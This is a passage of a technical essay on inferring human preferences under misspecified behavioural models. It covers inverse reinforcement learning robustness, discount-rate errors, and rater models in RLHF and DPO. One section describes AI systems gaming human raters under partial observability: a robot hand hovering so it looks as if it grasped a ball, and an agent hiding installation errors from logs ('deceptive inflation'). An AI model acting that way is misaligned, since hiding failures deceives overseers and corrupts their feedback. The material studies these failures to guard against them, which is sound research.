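Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's beliefs as part of the planner. Beliefs raise the same problem, but in a form that researchers can sometimes solve. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's reward function, beliefs and discount rate together. An observer who already knows one of these can infer more about the others. For instance, researchers have inferred tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, because there is little doubt about what the players want.

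Conversely, an observer who knows what a person believes can infer their preferences from what they do. Suppose that a café posts the chance that it will be open each day, and that a regular customer trusts the notice. If the customer sets out whenever the chance is at least 25% and stays home otherwise, a drink must be worth about four times the effort of the walk. If they then set out on a day with no notice, the observer can infer that they think the chance is at least 25%. This inference also requires the observer to assume that the customer wants a drink equally on both kinds of day.

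Where no such outside knowledge exists, an observer can still work out a range of possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the fact that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, including its beliefs about rewards. It then considers what the agent might do in a changed environment under every model that fits the behaviour so far. The range can be wide. For example, an observer who can't tell whether the person walks to the café out of thirst or love of walking can't say whether they will still go out after learning that the café has closed.

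## How large an error in inferred preferences a small modelling error can cause

Nobody has a perfect model of how people's preferences produce their behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Small modelling errors are guaranteed to cause only small errors in inferred preferences under extra assumptions, but not in general, and researchers disagree about how realistic those assumptions are. If the guarantee held in general, every improvement in psychology would make preference inference more reliable.

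Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy. The person really behaves according to another function, $g$. An observer with unlimited data sees the policy $g(R^\star)$ that follows from the person's true reward function, and settles on some reward function $R_h$ that would explain it, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^\star)$. The observer's model is robust to the error if this answer is always close to the truth:

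$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \text{ is close to } R_2, \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

The full definition of robustness also requires that the observer would infer preferences close to the true ones if the model were correct, and that the model can produce every policy the person might follow. A single counterexample rules out robustness, however odd its reward functions are.

### When two reward functions are close

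Two reward functions should count as close if acting on one is nearly as good as acting on the other. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back, with interest, on leaving, so no route gains from it.
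- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. If the café is open half the time, a walk worth −2 either way is equivalent to one worth 0 if the café turns out to be open and −4 if it turns out to be shut.

Shaping and redistribution don't affect what a Boltzmann-rational person does, so an observer can't detect them. This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same and the observer has described it correctly.

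In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked only whether the inferred and true reward functions were equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart they are. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards won't do. Preferring tea to coffee by 0.001 and preferring coffee to tea by 0.001 are almost the same list of numbers, but they recommend opposite choices. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance (from "standardised reward comparison") instead:

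1. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from $R$, find the smallest one, where size means the square root of the sum of squared rewards.
2. Divide it by its size, which removes differences of scale. Call the result $s(R)$.
3. The distance is $d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s(R_1) - s(R_2)\|$.

This distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between tea, coffee and water, worth 2, 1 and 0. With only one state, the first step subtracts the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1, and the second step turns these into 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Doubling all the rewards gives the same three numbers, so the distance is 0. Swapping tea and coffee gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives 1. A reward function that values all three drinks equally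 is 0.5 away from any that doesn't.

The STARC distance between the true reward function $R_1$ and a wrong one $R_2$ limits how much harm using $R_2$ can do. If an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under $R_2$, its loss under $R_1$, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_1$, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is also at least another constant times the distance, so a large distance means that some such switch would do damage.

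### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless for the three most common behavioural models in IRL. In one of these, maximum causal entropy, the agent values randomness in its choices as well as reward. This model is related to Boltzmann rationality.

| Observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
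| Optimal behaviour | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour treats every action as the person's best option, so any lapse leads to a false conclusion. A Boltzmann observer with the wrong $\beta$ only gets the scale of the preferences wrong. If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, an observer with $\beta = 1$ infers that tea is better by 1, and an observer with $\beta = 2$ infers that it is better by 0.5. All the other inferred preferences change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

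The standard in the second column of the table is more lenient because it concerns only the best policies. Suppose someone picks their favourite drink 90% of the time and each of two others 5% of the time, whatever they think of those two. A Boltzmann observer with $\beta = 1$ correctly infers the favourite and rates it above each of the others by $\ln 18$, or about 2.9. But the observer also concludes that the other two are equally good, when the person may strongly prefer one of them.

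Even this tolerance doesn't cover people with strong systematic biases. The thirsty walker usually sets out for a café that has shut, although staying home would be better. Because the walker's most frequent action is not the best one, the observer can be wrong even about which policy is best.

An observer might accept a small error in exchange for covering more cases. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate show that the STARC error is guaranteed to stay within $\epsilon$ if and only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within $\epsilon$ of the person's true one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two reward functions can differ by about 20% of their size after standardising.

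### Why a slightly wrong discount rate can do so much damage

None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would still leave the ranking of policies roughly right. A year later, they proved that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error, the inferred reward function may not be within 0.5 of the true one.

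Suppose someone can go home, which is worth 0, or stay out late and feel the effects the next day. Here are two possible reward functions for a night out:

| Tastes | Reward tonight | Reward tomorrow | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.91$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

At a discount rate of 0.9, people with mild and extreme tastes behave identically, so an observer who assumes this rate can't tell them apart. At 0.91, someone with mild tastes should go out and someone with extreme tastes should go home. If the person has mild tastes and actually discounts at 0.91, an observer who infers extreme tastes will wrongly advise them to go home.

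The extreme tastes differ from the mild ones by potential shaping at $\gamma_1 = 0.9$, with $\Phi = 1{,}000$ for being out and 0 everywhere else. In general, the return that a shaping term adds when someone discounts at a different rate, $\gamma_2$, is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^t\big[\gamma_1\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

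The first term on the right depends only on the starting state, so it can't affect any choice. If the two rates are equal, the second term disappears and the shaping is harmless. Otherwise the second term acts as an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi$ for reaching each state. For the night out, this is $-0.01 \times 1{,}000$, or −10, which is the difference between the two values in the last column of the table. If the error in the discount rate were a hundred times smaller, a $\Phi$ a hundred times larger would have the same effect, and the framework doesn't limit the size of $\Phi$.

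The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing a reward function that consists only of a shaping term with its negative. At $\gamma_1$, both make every policy equally good, so they lead to the same behaviour. At $\gamma_2$, they rank policies in opposite ways, so the distance between them is 1. Any single answer an observer gives must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, though by their formula the distance between unrelated (orthogonal) ones is about 0.71. Still, an error of 0.5 is no better than the observer could get by assuming that the person values everything equally.

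This is a problem because people rarely know the right discount rate. Published estimates for humans vary a good deal, and reinforcement learning researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. A new behavioural model is unlikely to avoid the problem, because the result applies to any model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which should include nearly all models with exponential discounting.

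Errors in the transition probabilities can cause similar errors in inferred preferences through redistribution. If the café is open half the time, a walk worth −2 whether the café is open or shut has the same average value as one worth 996 if it is open and −1,000 if it is shut. If the café is really open 51% of the time, the second walk is worth about 18 on average.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with rewards of ordinary size but a larger error about the environment. On an icy grid, someone who steps right slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, and if the moves to the left have the opposite rewards, both lead to the same behaviour on the ice. On dry ground, where only straight moves happen, the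 first favours going right and the second favours going left.

### When a tiny change in behaviour reverses the answer

An observer who knows the discount rate and the environment may still have slightly wrong data about what the person does. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to all small changes in policy if and only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

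This happens because weak preferences barely affect choices. With $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers tea by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and a person who prefers coffee by 0.01 picks tea 49.75% of the time. These preferences are the maximum STARC distance apart, but the choice probabilities differ by only half a percentage point.

Skalse and Abate show that an observer can't exclude people who hardly care by setting a minimum size for the reward function, because adding the same large shaping term to two reward functions makes both large without making either preference stronger. The first step of the STARC calculation removes such shaping, so a minimum size for the resulting reward function would exclude these cases. With a maximum as well, the Boltzmann model would never turn two clearly different reward functions into almost the same policy, so small enough changes in behaviour could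 cause only small errors. The result therefore applies to people with no clear preferences, for whom a wrong answer also matters little in absolute terms.

### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. When actions lie on a continuous scale, as steering angles do, they can take any behavioural model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the modelling error, and construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model by no more than that limit but whose preferences the observer gets badly wrong.

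The construction gives the person an odd preference for exactly the actions the observer happened to see. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets which end they prefer. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. The true value is close to 0, but the person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, fewer than one choice in a thousand falls inside it, so the policy as a whole is close to what the model predicts for the true $\theta$. An observer who watched for longer would therefore see numbers spread over the whole range and leaning towards 0. Hong and colleagues consider the case too contrived to matter in practice.

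Their main result is an upper bound. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the ones the observer infers, $\pi^\star$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy the observer's model predicts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot|s;\theta^\star)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^\star)\big)\Big],$$

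where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound has two conditions. The data must identify the reward parameters, and both policies must be strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the $\tilde\theta$ with the smallest average log-loss. Because of the curvature, the loss at $\theta^\star$ is higher than this minimum by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\|^2$. The true probabilities have the lowest average log-loss of any prediction, and the loss at $\theta^\star$ exceeds theirs by exactly the KL divergence. So $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\|^2$ is at most the KL divergence.

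For example, suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 1 and picks it 80% of the time, when a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts 73%. The KL divergence is 0.013. If the observer knows that the preference lies between −2 and 2, then $c$ is 0.105 and the error can be at most 0.49. The observer infers a preference of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so the error is 0.39. This bound loosens quickly if stronger preferences are possible, because when someone almost always picks the same option, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. If the range is −5 to 5, the bound rises to about 2.

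Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself when the observer has the wrong discount rate. If the person discounts at $\gamma^\star$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^\star|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. There is a similar bound for wrong transition probabilities. Both shrink to zero with the error, but the constants are enormous. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. An observer who thought all five actions equally likely would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 5$, or 1.6, so the bound says nothing useful until the two rates are much closer.

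### What happened in simulations and with people

The evidence for optimism therefore comes mainly from experiments. Hong and colleagues started with three grids of 8 × 4 squares. The goal was worth 3, a nearer "waypoint" was worth 1, and lava squares were worth nothing and trapped anyone who entered them. On 30% of moves, the simulated person slipped in a direction they hadn't chosen. The observer inferred the goal's value from 64 options between 1 and 4, assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational with correct beliefs. But some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the goal, and others were short-sighted, which made them too keen on the waypoint.

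The error in the inferred value grew with the bias, but less than proportionally to the KL divergence between the real and assumed policies, and it was small when the divergence was small. The size of the bias predicted the error less well than the divergence did, because the same mistake about slipping affected behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others were still learning the game. The results had the same pattern.

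Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the observer models that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy in different proportions. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the human policy's share rose, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large inference error.

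This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the observer had to learn only a single number within a known range in every experiment. The series of models in the human test also moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a real attempt to improve a model of people may correct one bias and introduce another.

### Where the two accounts really differ

The theorems are compatible. Strong log-concavity guarantees that parameters far apart produce policies far apart, and Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of separation is necessary for robustness to small changes in behaviour. The disagreement is about whether real problems have this property.

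They can't have it if the observer considers every possible reward function, because shaping changes the rewards without changing the policy. Hong and colleagues treat such ambiguity as a separate problem and assume it is absent. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate this assumption, and the night-out example shows why the two problems are hard to separate. In that example, the ambiguity between mild and extreme tastes and the error of 0.01 in the discount rate do harm only in combination.

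Strong log-concavity can also fail when there is only one parameter to learn. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best move if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This could happen if going up led to a choice of two prizes, worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, and another direction led to a prize worth 6. Going up would then be consistent with both low and high values of $\theta$, and a slight error in the model could switch the observer's inference from one to the other. Read literally, the assumption also fails in any state where the person's actions make no difference, such as the lava squares in the paper's own grids. That is less serious, because the argument for the bound requires the curvature only on average over the states the person visits.

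Skalse and Abate's assumptions are open to question too. They allow every possible reward function, and the error does damage in the night-out example only because the rewards are so large. If no reward could be larger than 10, the most extreme tastes equivalent to the mild ones would be 10 for tonight and −10 for tomorrow. At a discount rate of 0.91, the night out would then be worth 0.9 instead of 1, and the advice would stay the same. This limit wouldn't overturn the theorem, because a shaping term and its negative rank policies in opposite ways at $\gamma_2$ however small they are. But if rewards are limited and the error in the discount rate is small, no policy is much better than another under either of those two reward functions, so a wrong answer loses little reward in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might remove some of their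 counterexamples, but only if the true reward function is sure to be among those that remain. They considered earlier the case where only a single transition ever earns a reward. That restriction does remove the problem, because the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best, but it isn't much use.

Many inference methods favour small rewards, so they would infer mild tastes rather than extreme ones. This helps if the person has mild tastes, but not if they face large gains now and larger losses later, as people do when they drink or borrow money. For the example to work, however, the gains and losses must also cancel almost exactly.

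How bad the outcome looks also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the person has the extreme tastes and discounts at 0.91, and an assistant that has inferred mild tastes sends them out. They lose 9. This loss is very large by the STARC distance, because 9 is the whole gap between the best and worst options, but small compared with a pleasure of 901 and a hangover of 1,000. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, which can instead make a serious error look small. As they point out, someone could always design a new environment in which a small difference in parameters has large consequences.

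The optimistic results seem a fair guide when an observer has a few well-chosen parameters to learn and will use them in much the same environment. An AI system meant to learn human values in general has far more to learn, and its uses are much harder to predict, which is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Their theorems show that a small modelling error doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred preferences, but not that the resulting error will usually be large. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrong assumptions often left the observer worse off than having no data, even without an adversary, though the simulated biases were not always small.

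### Slightly mistaken experts

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a better guarantee for one kind of error, when an observer can choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Choosing the environments can resolve the ambiguity described above, and earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to do this. For example, if the hangover came two days after the night out instead of one, at a discount rate of 0.9 the night would still be worth 1 to someone with mild tastes, but 91 to someone with extreme ones. The paper adds a way to choose the most informative environments, which needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

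If the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the loss from acting on the inferred reward function has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other remains however much data is collected, but it is proportional to how far the expert's own behaviour falls short of the best possible, so it is small when the expert is only slightly mistaken.

If an expert is more or less random than the observer assumes, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless, but they look only at how the reward function ranks policies. Villin and colleagues also score how random the resulting behaviour is, which depends on the scale of the rewards.

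The guarantee assumes that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains what the expert does in every environment. An expert with false beliefs can easily violate this assumption. A walker who always thinks there is a 72% chance that the café is open will behave the same way whether it is open or shut. The only reward function that explains this behaviour in both cases assigns 4.48 to the walk itself and 0 to the drink, which is far from the true reward function.

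Skalse and Abate cite a large body of evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes humans better than exponential discounting, but leave open whether their result about discount rates has a counterpart for it. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because shaping cancels out only if each day's delay reduces value by the same proportion. For someone who, like Alice, divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$, adding 500 to tonight's pleasure and 1,000 to tomorrow's hangover makes no difference to whether they go out tonight. But if they are deciding today about tomorrow night, the extra pleasure adds 250 and the extra hangover subtracts 333, so they may plan to stay in. An observer who watched both kinds of decision could learn something about the size of the stakes that an exponential discounter would never reveal, but only if the observer's model allowed for hyperbolic discounting.

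## Wrong assumptions about human comparisons in language model training

Developers of language models mostly use comparisons to learn what people want. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices are easier to interpret than everyday behaviour such as visiting a café or putting off a paper, but developers still rely on a behavioural model to interpret them, and the usual model makes several assumptions that real raters violate.

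### From choices to scores

The usual behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. If answer $a$ has the score $r(a)$, raters choose it over answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Read backwards, the formula turns choices into scores, because the log-odds of each choice equal the difference between the two scores.

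In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

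where $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. If the language model can represent any policy, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. The solution above links every policy to a reward function, $r(y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the choices themselves. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

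$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\tau \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Suppose a model starts out giving two answers equally often, and raters prefer the first 73% of the time, so the first answer's score is 1 higher. With $\tau = 0.5$, both methods multiply the odds of the first answer by $e^2$, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time. Any error in the scores affects the model in the same way, and optimising the scores harder can make the damage worse.

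### One scale for all raters

A reward model gives each answer a single score, as if all raters had the same preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when raters' preferences differ and developers sample all pairs of answers equally often, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

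The loss is smallest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A > B > C and the other 45% rank them B > C > A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, and C averages 22.5%. Scores fitted to these comparisons therefore rank B first, 0.53 above A. That gap implies that raters choose B over A 63% of the time, but they do so only 45% of the time. No set of scores would match all three win rates, so these scores are only the best fit within a misspecified model.

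The best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons the developers collect. If they never ask anyone to compare B with C, scores that are 0.2 higher for A than for B and C can fit the remaining data exactly. A then ranks first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 45% prefer B to C and C to A. A would beat either rival in a majority vote, but the minority ranks it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Which answer should win may depend on how strongly raters feel, and we can't tell that from their choices. If the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 5, B has the highest average, 9.45 against A's 5.5. If the majority's values are instead 10, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1, A has the highest average, 5.5 against B's 1.45. Raters make the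 same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data.

Average utility isn't clearly the right standard either. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot gives college application advice, mostly to students from high-income families. These students would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which hurts the few students who need them. Taking into account how strongly users feel would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

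Raters who understand the voting rule can also exploit it. In the example with three answers, the majority could make A win by pretending to rank the answers A > C > B. B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, while A's would stay at 55%.

Hidden context can also come from the developers' instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of the prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

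Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer and rank answers by a score near the bottom of that range. This penalises answers that some raters like and others strongly dislike. The best version lowered the jailbreak figure to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method doesn't require a record of which instruction each rater followed, but it builds in a choice to give objections more weight than enthusiasm.

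### Raters who see only part of what happened

The second assumption is that raters know what they are judging. In an early experiment on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters approved because it looked as if it had grasped the ball. This problem is harder for raters of today's agents, since an agent may run hundreds of commands and leave only a short log.

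Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and judges by the expected return under that belief. If developers treat the rater's choices as fully informed, they learn how good the behaviour looks:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Here $s$ is what the agent did, $O(s)$ is what the rater saw of it, $B$ is the rater's belief about what happened, and $G$ is the true return.

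In the paper's main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second package. The attempt succeeds half the time. The agent can let any error appear in the log, or it can use a command that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have stopped after installing the driver as to have tried the second package, failed and hidden the error.

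| What happened | True return | What the log shows about the package | Return according to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Agent didn't try | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

Trying with errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 3. But hiding errors seems to the rater to be worth 4.5, so training favours it unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no output means a hidden failure.

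A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the attempt succeeds only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which gives a return of 1, but the rater would value the resulting silent log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows what happened. Training therefore favours the open attempt over stopping, even though the attempt will probably fail.

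Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better than the best policy and raters overestimate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which a policy has a lower true return than the best policy but raters underestimate it less. They prove that if the agent's behaviour fully determines what raters see, any policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these problems. Such a policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true return must be larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so raters must overestimate the policy more or underestimate it less.

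The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same choices. The misspecified model here is the developers' model of their raters. The agent itself doesn't need to have a false belief, unlike the flattering agent in *Epistemic Traps*.

Developers who knew what raters believed could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and the corrected method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth, the example in the table. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the raters' choices are compatible with a reward function that strongly favours switching them off. Lang and colleagues also prove that when the raters' choices do determine the return, small enough errors about the raters' beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred return. This is a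 stronger guarantee than Skalse and Abate found possible for errors about discount rates, although the constant of proportionality can be large.

Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about everything an agent might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that raters think in terms of a few features and add up the value of the ones they notice. In one example, a rater scores pieces of code, misses the security flaw in one of them and sees none in the others. The scores then don't depend on what the rater thinks of security flaws, so even a reward function that favours flaws fits the scores perfectly.

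Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the rater notices solves the problem, as long as the developers know that the rater missed the other flaw. Suppose working code is worth 2 points and a flaw subtracts 5. The rater gives the code with the missed flaw a 2 and the code with the noticed flaw a −3. Developers who know which flaw the rater noticed can work out both values. Developers who assume that the rater noticed both flaws would infer from the first score that a flaw subtracts nothing and from the second that it subtracts 5, and might settle on the average, 2.5.

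The developers' model of the rater can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can, and the scores then leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may include the features that people use, but this is still only a proposal. A richer set of features is more likely to include the rater's own, but removing the ambiguity then takes more data.

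### Judging decisions instead of totals

When raters compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, the standard method assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. In their example, one clip shows a fast car heading straight for a brick wall, but ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second contains any damage.

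Knox and colleagues propose that raters prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the return that the agent's decisions gave up. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts out safe, with $V^* = 0$, and ends where a crash is certain, with $V^* = -100$, so its regret is 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, with $V^* = -1$, loses 1 and ends safe, so its regret is 0. If raters went by total reward, they would choose the car that is about to crash 73% of the time. If they went by regret, they would almost never choose it.

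The regret model predicted real people's choices in a simple grid game better than total reward did, and it led to policies that served the players' objective better. In theory, unlimited comparisons based on regret also reveal a reward function with the right optimal policies, which comparisons based on total reward don't always do. But the regret model makes the demanding assumption that raters can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely in areas where raters have little expertise.

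If raters really do judge by regret, most developers have been using the wrong behavioural model, yet their methods work fairly well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. What the developers learn in this case is the optimal advantage of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available:

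$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages. An agent that treats advantages as rewards can therefore get at most 0 at each step, and it gets 0 by always taking the best action. The mistake leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

If estimation errors make the learned value of the best action 0.1 instead of 0 in several states, the agent can gain reward forever by circling between them. Knox and colleagues find that picking the action with the highest learned value in each state would be safer and simpler than treating the values as rewards to add up.

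Developers of language models usually score each reply in a conversation by itself and ignore its effect on later turns. This looks like a mistake if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because raters have then already considered where the reply is likely to lead. Knox and colleagues thus describe a case in which wrongly assuming that the score is a reward does little harm, partly because ignoring later turns makes up for it.

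### When the model cannot express the scores

DPO's derivation assumes that the language model can represent every possible policy, which real models can't do because they have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation matters even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each policy the model can represent corresponds to one reward function. If the true reward function isn't among these, DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons in the data.

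The paper's example has three answers: good (worth 1), best (worth 2) and poor (worth 0). The model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and initially gives each answer a third of the time. The probabilities of the good, best and poor answers are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the model can make the good answer more likely only by making the best one less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the good and the poor answer. Raters choose the good one 73% of the time, and DPO with $\tau = 1$ matches this by raising $\theta$ to about 1. These are the results, along with those of RLHF using an accurate reward model:

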